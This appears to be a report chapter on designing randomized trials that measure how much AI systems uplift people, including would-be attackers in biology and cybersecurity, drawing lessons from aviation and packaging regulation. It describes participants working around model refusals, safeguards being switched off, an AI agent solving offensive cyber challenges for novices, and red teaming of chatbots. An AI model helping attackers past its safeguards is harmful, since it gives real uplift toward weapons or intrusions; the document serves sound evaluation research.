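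Regulators had worried about such injuries for years. Correspondence published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows that one of its advisory groups approved a report in 1993 on how to eliminate or reduce them. The current Code of Federal Regulations allows manufacturers to replace a full demonstration with a combination of analysis and testing if the head of the FAA finds that this would give equivalent data. The FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012) offers guidance on both methods. For AI, the equivalent would be to combine tests of the model alone with results from earlier human trials. It matters that the regulator, not the manufacturer, decides whether the substitute is good enough.

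The participants were also unlike ordinary passengers. *A380 evacuation test a success?* (Amos, 2006), a blog post by a researcher who had modelled evacuations of the A380, notes that half of them were Airbus employees and the other half came from local gyms. Gym members can meet quotas for age and sex and still be fitter than the average traveller. The rule requires people "in normal health". It does not require smoke, children or passengers in wheelchairs, and volunteers in a hangar do not fear for their lives.

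So the 78 seconds is a poor forecast of how long it would take to empty a burning A380. The test works better as a standard that every design has to meet under the same conditions. An aircraft that fails with healthy volunteers would almost certainly do worse in a crash, while one that passes has only met a minimum. A pass with unrepresentative participants is therefore weaker evidence than a failure, and the same is true of an AI trial whose participants are less capable or less determined than real attackers.

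### What "significantly uplift" leaves open

AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model is supposed to trigger stronger precautions. The policies define these thresholds with phrases such as "significantly uplift". Suppose a policy calls for stronger safeguards if a model can significantly uplift beginners who want to make a biological weapon. A real policy may define the attacker more closely, but a trial would need much more detail than this example gives.

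| | Child-resistant package | Aircraft evacuation | "Significantly uplift beginners" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Children of 42 to 51 months; adults of 50 to 70 | Full load, with quotas for age and sex | Beginners, with no stated limit on skill |
| Doing what | Opening the package | Reaching the ground in the dark through half the exits | Making a weapon, with no stated task |
| Time allowed | 5 minutes, then 5 more | 90 seconds | Not stated |
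| Compared with | Nothing | Nothing | Not stated |
| Pass mark | 85% and 80% of children fail; 90% of adults succeed | Everyone is out | Not "significantly" |
| Unclear result | Test 50 more children | Does not arise | Not stated |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert-level work without specifying whether the people in the comparison group already have AI help. If they do, each new model is compared only with the previous one, and many small increases could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold.

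"Significantly" could mean "by a lot" or "statistically significantly". An effect can be statistically significant in a large trial but too small to matter, or large enough to be dangerous but not statistically significant in a small trial. "By a lot" could also refer to a ratio or a difference. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 0.4% quadruples it but adds only 0.3 percentage points, whereas raising it from 30% to 48% adds 18 points but multiplies it by only 1.6.

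Even "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares its use in documents from 2024 and 2025. RAND counted any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, described uplift studies as a way to assess how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic used the word with a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gave no definition that an investigator could apply. OpenAI seldom used the word, and used it to mean the improvement in a model's performance from one version to the next.

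These differences affect what counts as evidence. If a chatbot helps students pass a chemistry exam, that is uplift under RAND's definition but has little to do with the Security Institute's. A model that scores ten points more than its predecessor on a benchmark shows uplift under OpenAI's definition, even if no person has used it. Two companies could therefore both report "no significant uplift" after measuring different things.

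A usable pass mark therefore needs a number, a comparison group and a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a company decided that doubling beginners' success rate would be too much. The laboratory trial's primary outcome was compatible with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. A rule to add safeguards only when a trial shows a doubling would not require them after this result, but a rule to add them unless a trial rules out a doubling would. The packaging test avoids this problem because everyone knows beforehand which counts mean "pass", "fail" and "keep testing".

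The *Principles and Guidelines* paper also recommends a stricter threshold of statistical significance for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This would reduce false positives, which makes sense when a company claims that its product helps people. When the claim is that a model is dangerous, the stricter threshold would also make real dangers harder to establish, and missing one might do far more harm than a false alarm. A safety trial needs a threshold that takes into account the harm from both mistakes.

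Companies have some reason to avoid setting a numerical pass mark. Nobody knows how well success in a trial predicts success in a real attack, so any figure would be partly arbitrary, and a developer might aim to land just below it. But the 85% mark for packaging is arbitrary too, and forecasters have already tried to roughly convert trial results into real-world risk by estimating how much a 25% success rate in the laboratory trial would raise the risk of an outbreak. A provisional number with a date for revising it would be better than a threshold described only in words.

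### Stand-ins for attackers

A proxy participant is a person who stands in for someone investigators can't recruit. Sometimes the only obstacle is money, as it was for one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, who studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Investigators can't openly recruit real attackers, and the students or professionals who take their place differ from them in motives, incentives and the constraints they work under.

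The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to study people with less skill than expert hackers. In the resulting study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI tools between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants came from different skill tiers, from novices to technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges that made up a complete operation against a practice system.

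On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues say the evidence that novices gained more is limited.

If the 157 people had formed only two tiers of equal size, each tier would have had about 39 people in each arm. When around a third of people succeed, chance alone typically shifts the gap between two groups of that size by about ten points. An 18-point gap is therefore suggestive but not convincing, and the difference between 18 and 5 is even less certain because each figure has its own error. The trial is consistent with AI helping novices more, but also with AI helping both tiers equally.

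The pattern within the chains may be more informative. Novices gained most on the opening questions, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They suggest that AI gave people a mix of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. The choice of proxies matters a great deal here, because a volunteer who gets stuck has little reason to continue, and encouragement from a chatbot might make a large difference. A committed criminal already has a reason to continue, so part of the uplift might disappear for them.

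Proxies could also make the uplift look smaller than it would be for real attackers. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. A determined attacker might work around the refusals or switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Because these two biases push in opposite directions, investigators can't correct for them just by adding a margin to the result. They can reduce the biases by paying for success as well as attendance, allowing more time, or recruiting people who already enjoy hard security puzzles.

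RAND also reported that novices who completed a challenge finished it 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not statistically significant either, and the comparison includes only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, so the true benefit could be larger than measured.

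The claim was about the chatbots of 2025, but the available systems soon changed. In April 2026, a RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model operate a computer instead of only giving advice. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions that reflected no real knowledge of cybersecurity. The participants had been allowed eight hours with the chatbots, and most had failed on the harder challenges.

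Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do these tasks. They did not test this with novices, and people often get worse results with a model than the model gets alone, as the study of medical advice showed. The gap is probably smaller here, because the user only has to start the tool and restart it when it stalls. The practice systems had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include people or programs that can detect and respond to an attack. The 2025 trial is still sound evidence about chatbots, but a policymaker who read it as evidence about AI in general would have been wrong within months.

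### Beginners or experts

Several misuse trials have concentrated on beginners, which critics argue is the wrong group to watch. They reason that an expert knows what to ask, recognizes a wrong answer and may need help with only one step, so experts should benefit from more capable models before beginners do. By the time a trial shows a clear benefit for beginners, experts may have been benefiting for a year or more. The critics also cite past attackers with scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior biodefence researcher.

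The usual reply is that there are far more beginners than experts. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a country of 300 million people would contain 300 of them, while its 200,000 biology PhDs would contain, on average, 0.2. On these invented numbers, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. But a beginner's chance of success may be close to zero, in which case a ratio of 1,500 is plausible. A decision about a particular model should depend on how much the model raises each group's chance of success, and a small rise among experts could outweigh a large proportional rise among beginners.

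Starting with beginners is practical because investigators can define them with a simple limit on experience and recruit them in large numbers. Experts are expensive and busy, which keeps groups small, and they vary so much that random assignment leaves bigger differences between those groups. One way around this is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a matched task without it, in random order, and investigators compare the expert's two results. The tasks must be equally difficult, and what an expert learns from the AI system on the first may help with the second.

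Beginners are also the right participants when a company claims that a model is safe to release because unskilled people still can't carry out an attack with it. A null result supports only that claim. A trial with beginners is almost irrelevant to the claim that the model would not help a trained group get past its remaining obstacles.

RAND's use of skill tiers looks like the better model, provided that each tier has enough people and suitable tasks. If nearly everyone in both arms fails a task, the results can't show whether AI helped. On RAND's harder chains, more skilled participants might have revealed an effect of the 2025 chatbots that its novices and technical users could not.

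## Building the test setting

Investigators have to build a room, a laboratory or a piece of software where people will do the task, and decide how far to close it off from the outside world. In a closed setting, everyone does the same tasks with the same tools, so investigators can trace a difference in results to the AI system. In an open setting, people use the system in their own work, with colleagues, interruptions and other software around them. The result is closer to what will happen after release, but harder to explain. Ibrahim and colleagues call the first kind of test "controlled" and the second "grounded".

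The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed described the same trade-off. Long, realistic studies give participants more chances to swap tips or use forbidden tools, while short, closed ones may not reflect how people really use AI. One interviewee running a cybersecurity study was unsure whether its practice environments resembled real networks, and questioned the value of measuring uplift in an unrealistic setting.

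Fidelity is how closely a test setting matches the real one in the respects that affect the result. A setting can restrict participants in some of these respects and leave them free in others. Active Site, for instance, controlled which websites participants in its laboratory could reach but let them choose their own methods. Investigators therefore need to work out which features of the real situation matter for their claim, and spend their money on reproducing those.

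### What investigators have to build

Task materials often make a test easier than real life by supplying information that people would normally have to find. In the council example, staff receive a folder of documents about the flood-defence plan. At work they would have to search for those documents, and an AI assistant might help a lot with the search or point them to sources that don't exist. Investigators can leave the search out, but the result then applies only to the writing.

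Participants also need the tools that real users have, and those tools must stay the same throughout the study. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests while the team was designing its experiment, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at once, the arms remain comparable, but the result describes a system that changed during the study. The comparison becomes less reliable when only some participants have the new version. Investigators can ask the provider to keep one version available for the whole study. They should also record the settings around the model, including its hidden instructions, safety filters and add-ons, because a change to any of these can alter the results.

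Logs show where an attempt went wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an "interaction trace", a record of the user's clicks, typing and edits, the model's responses, and details such as the type of device. Researchers can't tell from a final mark whether a participant never asked the right question or ignored a correct answer, but they usually can from a trace. However, people who know that every keystroke is being recorded may avoid asking anything embarrassing.

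Time limits can change what a trial seems to show. Suppose a task takes most people nine hours without AI and six hours with it. Under an eight-hour limit, most of the AI arm succeeds and most of the control arm fails, so AI appears to enable people to do a task they otherwise couldn't. Under a 12-hour limit, nearly everyone succeeds and AI only saves time. Both results are correct, but the 12-hour result is closer to the situation of an attacker with months to spare.

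Payment also affects how carefully participants check what the AI system wrote. A participant on a flat fee has little reason to check it, unlike an employee whose manager will read the report. A bonus for correct work restores some of that motivation, but a bonus for speed weakens it, because copying the system's first answer is the quickest way to finish.

If the real task is dangerous, investigators need a harmless stand-in that requires the same difficult steps. Many AI systems refuse dangerous requests but answer harmless ones, so a trial with even a good stand-in may overstate how much help an attacker would get from a product with its refusals switched on. Investigators can measure refusals separately, by giving the model the dangerous requests without any participants, and report the two results together.

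### How regulators qualify a flight simulator

Aviation regulators have made simulator fidelity something an inspector can check. US airlines once used simulators only to supplement training in a real aircraft. In 1980, regulators began to allow more, and sometimes all, of the required training and testing to take place in simulators, according to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006). The amount allowed depends on the simulator's qualification level.

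A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2006) divides full flight simulators into four levels, from A to D, with D the highest. A Level C or D simulator must have all the working equipment a pilot needs to earn a licence or rating. A Level A or B simulator needs only enough for the part of the training and testing done in a simulator.

Qualifying a flight simulator starts with test pilots flying a planned set of manoeuvres in the real aircraft. They record their control inputs, the weather, the aircraft's weight and balance, and anything else needed to repeat the flight in the simulator. The simulator's sponsor, typically an airline or training centre, then repeats the manoeuvres and compares the simulator's response with the aircraft's, using a stated tolerance for each test. A pilot qualified on the aircraft also flies the relevant tasks in the simulator and confirms that it handles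 like the aircraft, noting any exceptions. The FAA does its own evaluation before approving the simulator.

A simulator that passes receives a Statement of Qualification, which the sponsor must display in or next to it. The statement identifies the exact aircraft, including its engines and instruments, and lists the simulator's level, the tasks it covers, any untested tasks, and any departures from the standard that the FAA allowed. To use the simulator for something else, the sponsor must apply again, and the simulator must pass an evaluation for the new use.

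Approval covers particular uses because a good match on one task is weak evidence of a good match on another. A simulator could reproduce a normal landing almost perfectly and still teach pilots the wrong response to a stall if nobody had compared its behavior in a stall with a real aircraft's.

Approval can also lapse. The sponsor has to repeat the measured tests every year, do a functional check of the simulator in the 24 hours before each use, and keep a log of faults. If a component breaks, nobody may use the simulator for manoeuvres that depend on it. A simulator that is moved, "regardless of distance", loses its qualification until it passes another evaluation or the FAA decides it doesn't need one. When new data about the aircraft become available, the sponsor has ten days to tell the FAA and 45 days to explain when it will incorporate them, or why it won't.

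### A fidelity statement for an AI test

Investigators could publish a similar statement for an AI test setting. The table below sketches one for the council's trial, with invented figures.

| | Flight simulator | Council's report-writing trial |
|---|---|---|
| Represents | One aircraft type, with its engines and instruments | Council staff writing three-page briefings with one version of the assistant |
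| Compared with | Flight-test data | 40 briefings that staff wrote last year, with time records |
| Closeness of match | Within a tolerance on each test | Median writing time within 20%; similar number of sources cited |
| Judged by | A pilot qualified on the aircraft | Two officers who write such briefings |
| Known differences | Exceptions and departures from the standard | Documents supplied; no interruptions; nobody will act on the briefing |
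| Suitable for | Listed tasks | Quality and speed of first drafts |
| Not suitable for | Untested tasks | Finding sources; reports that take weeks |
| Lapses | After a missed test or a move | When the assistant or the council's template changes |

Investigators could easily copy the 24-hour check by sending the AI system the same 20 questions each morning and looking for changes in its answers or refusals. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the team would need to know how much variation is normal before treating a difference as a sign of an update.

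The "compared with" row would be much harder to fill in for a misuse trial. Aircraft data can be collected by flying the aircraft, but nobody has detailed records of a representative set of biological attacks. The investigators would have to rely on a few past cases and expert judgement, and they should make that clear in their statement. People are also less predictable than aircraft, so a setting that matches how users behaved last year may not match how they behave this year.

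The FAA faces a milder version of this problem when a new type of aircraft has only preliminary data. It can grant a simulator interim qualification based on predictions that the manufacturer has checked against a limited set of flight tests. This qualification normally expires after two years. An AI test setting could have a provisional statement on similar terms, although two years would be far too long for most AI systems.

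### ARIA: three ways of testing the same application

Most investigators build a setting for one trial and then take it apart. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to create a reusable one with its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people ordinarily use it. ARIA is not a certification programme, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out, so an application can't pass or fail the way a simulator can.

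Five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning a trip.

These tasks stood in for more serious ones. According to the instructions to red teamers (NIST, 2025), plot spoilers represented private, proprietary or dangerous information. An application could break the rules by revealing a spoiler or by withholding harmless information about the series. Meal planning represented the risks of personalization, such as harmful bias. Trip planning represented confident falsehoods, so a red teamer might try to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

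The field testers received much looser instructions. They first chatted about any topic they liked, then worked through the three tasks using their own questions, stopping when they felt they had what they needed. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire, and trained annotators assessed the conversations.

NIST published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. A meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, so its score was highest in the test that involved no users. An application for the television task showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.29 in model testing, 3.55 in red teaming and 4.29 in field testing.

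Part of these gaps could come from the scoring, since the levels did not use identical questions. But annotators answered five of the questions about the meal planner at all three levels, and the levels came out in the same order on four of them. The choice of prompts could also explain the gaps. Model testing of the meal planner used only eight fixed prompts, including one that few ordinary users would write, which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

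Annotators in the pilot also found it hard to judge even harmless conversations. They considered whether an application had broken its rules 741 times, and could not tell in 111 (15%) of them. The team decided which questions counted towards which quality only after testing, but NIST says this step could become part of the design in future. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring method and cautions that, until the method can account for uncertainty, it is better suited to describing AI models than to comparing them.

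ARIA's scores are therefore weak evidence of which application is safest. The pilot's more useful result is that a product's apparent risk can depend heavily on who is asking the questions. The pilot had no comparison group without AI, so it did not measure uplift. Its stand-ins also need to be validated. A chatbot that withholds a plot twist may not protect a medical record, which researchers could check by giving the same chatbot invented medical records to protect. NIST is suitably modest in describing field testing as use under "pseudo-real world conditions".

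### FRAME: remote panels and scripted runs

Schwartz and Waters, who helped write ARIA's plan, have since proposed a larger facility, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of people would use commercial AI systems from their own computers to work through realistic scenarios. Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same scenarios without human participants.

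The software would log whether participants used the AI system, how many steps they took, when they overrode its advice and whether they went back to their old way of working. Participants would also describe what happened in their own words. Human reviewers and a language model would label both the human and the scripted sessions using the same criteria. If the scripted sessions went smoothly but people kept giving up, the problem would probably be in how people and the system worked together, which scripted tests alone would miss.

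*Reality Check* (2025) argues that leaks of test material are also less likely in field testing than in benchmarking, because nobody can easily anticipate what thousands of different testers will type. By contrast, a developer can train a model on a published list of questions.

FRAME would rely heavily on proxy tasks. Researchers can't ethically make people emotionally dependent on a chatbot, so Schwartz and Waters suggest scenarios that reproduce some of the mechanisms behind dependence, with safeguards. To study workplaces without exposing an organization's private data, they would recreate its procedures and recruit people such as nurses or civil servants to follow them. They acknowledge that an unvalidated proxy can become a misleading shortcut, such as treating a pass on a safety filter as proof of safe behaviour.

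The paper proposes a design, reports no trials, and leaves the exact formulas for its measures to later work. The proposal is mainly about observing how people use AI. To estimate what an AI system changes, FRAME would need to randomly assign some participants to do the same scenarios without the system. Once a panel and a set of scenarios exist, adding such a group should be fairly cheap, which may be the best argument for building a shared facility.

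### Replacing people with simulated users

Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, so researchers have tried to replace them with simulated users, which are language models playing human participants. In *HAICOSYSTEM*, an early example, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran about 8,700 simulated conversations between users and AI agents (AI systems that can operate other software). They wrote 132 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance. In each one, OpenAI's GPT-4o played a user with a personality and a goal, which the agent could not see. Some users were malicious, such as one who tried to get a controlled medicine without a proper check.

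The agents showed a safety risk in 62% of cases. Conversations with several turns revealed up to three times as many risks as a benchmark of single questions. But the setting was almost entirely simulated. GPT-4o played the user, generated the responses of the software the agent was operating, and judged whether the agent had behaved safely. To test whether this distorted the results, Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a Google model as user and judge, and found similar overall trends.

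People also checked 100 of the conversations and found the simulated user believable in 92 of them. This is reassuring about the quality of the writing, but it is much weaker evidence that real people would behave the same way. A conversation can be believable even if real users seldom have one like it, such as one in which a patient lists every symptom in order.

In their study of medical advice, Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patients in the scenarios they had given to real participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, whereas real participants using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time. A team that had tested only with simulated patients would have missed most of the failure. One likely reason for the gap is that a language model describes symptoms fully and understands the reply, which many participants did not.

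Newer models may imitate people better, but they may also be more articulate and knowledgeable, which would make them worse stand-ins for a confused patient. Schwartz and Waters propose basing simulated users on records of how real participants behaved. This should help, but researchers would have to test the simulated users on people and AI systems outside those records. The simulated users should also match the spread of human behaviour, including how often people give up, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

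Crash-test dummies show how a stand-in can leave people out. For decades, the standard dummy in US frontal crash tests represented a man of average size. The female dummy that regulators later added was the size of a very small woman, about five feet tall, and was largely a scaled-down version of the male one. Women have been more likely than men to be seriously injured in comparable crashes, although the gap is smaller in newer cars and the dummies are only one possible cause. A simulated user could have the same flaw if it imitated only fluent, confident writers well.

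Before a trial, simulated users can reveal broken software, unclear instructions and obvious failures of the AI system. Whether or not a simulated user obtains dangerous help, investigators still need to test whether a person could.

### Signs of an unrealistic or leaking setting

A small pilot with real participants will expose many faults while there is still time to fix them. The signs below are worth looking for in both the pilot and the full trial. None of them is proof, because most also have innocent explanations.

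| Possible fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The task is too easy or too hard | Nearly everyone in both arms succeeds, or nearly everyone fails |
| The instructions do the user's work | Many participants paste the task into the AI system, and its first reply solves it |
| The time limit is too short | Many attempts end unfinished in the last few minutes, with progress still steady |
| Participants don't care about the result | Long idle periods; people stop as soon as they qualify for payment |
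| A necessary tool is missing | Repeated attempts to open the same blocked website or program |
| The AI system has changed | Refusals or the length of answers shift suddenly on one date |
| Earlier participants have passed on answers | Later groups do better in both arms and skip the usual intermediate steps |
| The control arm is using AI | Large blocks of polished text appear at once, or network records show visits to AI services |

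## Choosing the comparison and keeping the groups apart

In the council example, the assistant's uplift depended on whether the comparison group had a search engine or an experienced colleague. Investigators have to choose what the comparison group gets and then make sure it doesn't use the system, which is hard when most people have a chatbot on their phone.

### What the comparison group gets

The right control condition depends on the decision that the trial is meant to inform.

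| Control condition | What the difference shows | A decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | What the system adds to people's own knowledge | Whether to allow AI in a closed-book exam |
| Internet without AI | What the system adds to information anyone can look up | Whether a model gives attackers help they could not find by searching |
| An older AI system | What the new version adds to the one people already have | Whether to release or buy the new version |
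| A human expert | Whether the system can match skilled help | Whether to use the system where experts are scarce |

If the control group has no tools, the study usually overstates the system's effect, because few people work without any tools. Using an older system as the control can understate the effect, because small gains from one version to the next can add up unnoticed. A company that always compares a new model with its previous one therefore needs to include an internet-only control group from time to time.

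The internet-only control used to be simple, but search engines now answer many questions with AI. Investigators who leave those answers in are comparing the system with another, weaker AI system, while those who remove them are comparing it with a version of the internet that fewer and fewer people use. Zhang and colleagues removed them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) left them in, banning generative AI from the control condition of a trial with programmers but allowing ordinary search engines, some of which use AI behind the scenes. Leaving the AI in suits a question about what a product adds today, and removing it suits a question about what AI has added altogether. Either way, participants can still come across web pages written by AI.

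One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that this problem is older than chatbots. Studies of AI coding assistants compare them with programming software that already autocompleted words and lines, and people once called some of that software AI too. Other interviewees wanted researchers to agree on standard sets of control tools for common settings, such as a law office or a university laboratory, so that they could compare results across trials.

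### The same scores against three comparisons

The biology study by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison matters, because it allows several comparisons on the same problems. On a virology test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts with the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5% and far below the 49.2% that AI models scored alone. Depending on the comparison, AI can seem to help novices a lot, to bring them roughly level with experts, or to be something they use badly.

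The comparison with experts is weaker evidence than the comparison between novices, because expertise was not randomly assigned and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates. AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

The novices with science and programming backgrounds were assigned at random, but the ten from other fields switched between the two conditions in a fixed order. As in any crossover trial, what these ten learned from a model on one task could help them on the next task without AI. That would make AI look less helpful than it is.

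AI access made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The investigators had given both groups the scientific paper that the problem was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of what AI could have contributed, because participants had to read the right literature but no longer had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result can't support much. Still, it is a warning to anyone designing a control condition, because an AI system can't help by supplying what investigators have already given to both groups.

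Novices with AI did beat the models working alone on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth with a person helps on open-ended questions. However, the investigators stopped using the test early because a few participants had found its questions posted in full online, which may account for some of the novices' lead.

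### Defining the AI condition

"Access to AI" is too vague to describe what a trial group receives. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Companies following it would state the exact model version, which safety measures were active, and how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model. The standard is mainly for benchmarks, but a human trial needs the same details, along with the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions to the model), the tools the model can use, and any training the participants received.

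Whether a model's safeguards are on or off matters most in misuse trials. A company that tests a model only with its safeguards on may make it look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way around them. A trial estimates what an attacker could learn from the model itself if the safeguards are off, and what an attacker would learn from the product if they are on. Hong and colleagues turned them off for their laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues left them on and report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting risky information. But this figure counts participants who gave no indication of difficulty, which would include people who never made a request that the model would refuse.

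Investigators also have to decide whether the treatment is using AI or being allowed to use it. When Becker and colleagues allowed AI on a task, programmers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. In the labelled screen recordings, programmers used no AI on 16.4% of these tasks. The trial therefore measured the effect of allowing AI, which is what an employer controls. A trial that forced people to use AI would measure the effect of using it, and would probably make the tool look worse, because people would have to use it even where they knew it was no help.

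Medicine already has rules for reporting trials of AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the SPIRIT-AI standard requires investigators to state before a trial what the system is for, what data it takes in, how people will interact with it, and how they will handle updates. A companion standard, CONSORT-AI, covers what they report afterwards. The paper argues that both standards assume a system that mostly stays the same, whereas a company can change a chatbot during a trial without telling anyone.

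### When the model changes partway through

Suppose the council's report-writing trial lasts three months and the company updates the assistant halfway through. The old version raises marks by four points and the new one by ten. If everyone in the AI arm switches on the same day, and equal numbers write their briefings before and after the switch, the trial will find an uplift of about seven points. The comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of an assistant that improved during the trial, not the effect of either version. That may be what a council deciding on a yearly subscription wants to know. A government deciding whether the new version is safe would need the ten-point figure for that version alone.

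An update does more damage to a trial when it reaches only some participants, as when a company releases it to a few accounts first. The AI arm then receives a mixture of treatments that nobody can specify. If the company updates its heaviest users first, a comparison of the two versions within that arm also can't separate the effect of the better model from differences between heavy users and the rest.

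Timing can distort the comparison too. If the control arm works in spring and the AI arm in autumn, the apparent effect includes anything else that changed in between. If a trial compares two models and only one is updated partway through, the result no longer shows which of the original two was better. The control condition can also change, for example if a search engine adds AI answers during the trial.

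Investigators can protect the comparison from an update to the AI system by filling both arms at the same rate each week, so that the same share of each arm is tested before the update. They can also write down in advance how they will handle an update. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they want companies to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, but this depends on the companies' cooperation, and the version tested may be out of date by publication. To keep their study realistic, Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through. They found no significant effect on the results, but only 11% of participants used it, so there was little chance of finding one.

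### AI literacy

AI literacy is a person's skill at getting useful work out of an AI system. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably gain little from it in a trial but might succeed after six months of practice. A small uplift can therefore mean either that the system is weak or that the participants don't yet know how to use it.

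Investigators can measure AI literacy by asking people about it or by testing them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) used a self-report questionnaire. People who had played the part of a language model in training scored 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group. The gap is a little over half the typical spread between people, but people can feel more knowledgeable without getting better answers.

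*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested behaviour instead, by checking whether school students noticed that a prompt left out information the task required. Its findings suggest that a short workshop can help students control how they use a language model. But the students were tested only two days after the workshop, and researchers running a trial that lasts for weeks need to know whether such training wears off. Timetables determined which students attended, so differences between classes may explain some of the result. The AI condition also varied, because students used different public chatbots when they could not all get access to the same one.

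A behavioural test seems better for most trials. Investigators could ask everyone to solve an unrelated problem with a chatbot before assigning them to arms, and record who answers correctly.

They can then use the scores to balance the arms. Suppose 20 of 100 participants are skilled AI users. If investigators split all 100 at random into two equal arms, one arm will get at least 14 of the 20 about 8% of the time. If they randomly split the skilled users and the rest in half separately, each arm will always get ten skilled users. Researchers call this stratified randomization. It balances only what investigators have measured, and it doesn't make the participants resemble the people the trial is about.

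Practitioners also reported selecting participants by skill, training everyone, and adjusting for skill in the analysis. Selection makes the result clearer but limits it to people like those selected. Some of the "novices" recruited by Zhang and colleagues were new to biology but had experience writing prompts and evaluating language models. Adjusting for skill works only with enough participants at each skill level. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier experience with language models changed how much AI helped people grow cells, but their 153 participants were too few to rule it out.

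AI literacy also rises over time, which makes trials from different years hard to compare. If uplift is larger in 2027 than in 2025, the models may have improved, or people may have become better at using them. Investigators could separate these explanations by giving one arm of the later trial the old model, if the company still offers it.

### What a placebo does that nothing can do for AI

In a drug trial, the investigators usually control the supply of the experimental drug, so people in the comparison group can't easily buy it. They receive a placebo, an inactive pill that looks the same. Because neither patients nor their doctors know who has the real drug, both groups feel similar hope and disappointment, and patients in the comparison group have less reason to look for the drug elsewhere.

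One of the researchers who spoke to Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in chatbot trials than in drug trials, especially when the control group has the internet. Participants in chatbot trials also know whether they are talking to an AI system.

A very weak chatbot would be a poor placebo because people who followed its bad advice could do worse than they would have with no chatbot. The real system would then look more helpful than it is. Blinding works better when a trial compares two useful AI systems. In the study of medical advice by Bean and colleagues, participants with a chatbot did not know which of the three models they had. A trial like that can compare models fairly, but it needs another arm to show whether any of them is better than having no AI.

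Without a placebo, participants' expectations affect the result. Those with AI may try harder because they are excited to have it, or check their work less because they trust it. Those without it may become discouraged. Some programmers in the trial by Becker and colleagues said they used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, but AI slowed them down about as much as it did the others.

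Paskov and colleagues note that participants' expectations are not always a flaw in a study. When the council gives all its staff an assistant, they will know they have it, and any enthusiasm or laziness that results will be part of the assistant's effect. The council should want its study to include those reactions, but a researcher comparing the quality of two models' advice should want to exclude them.

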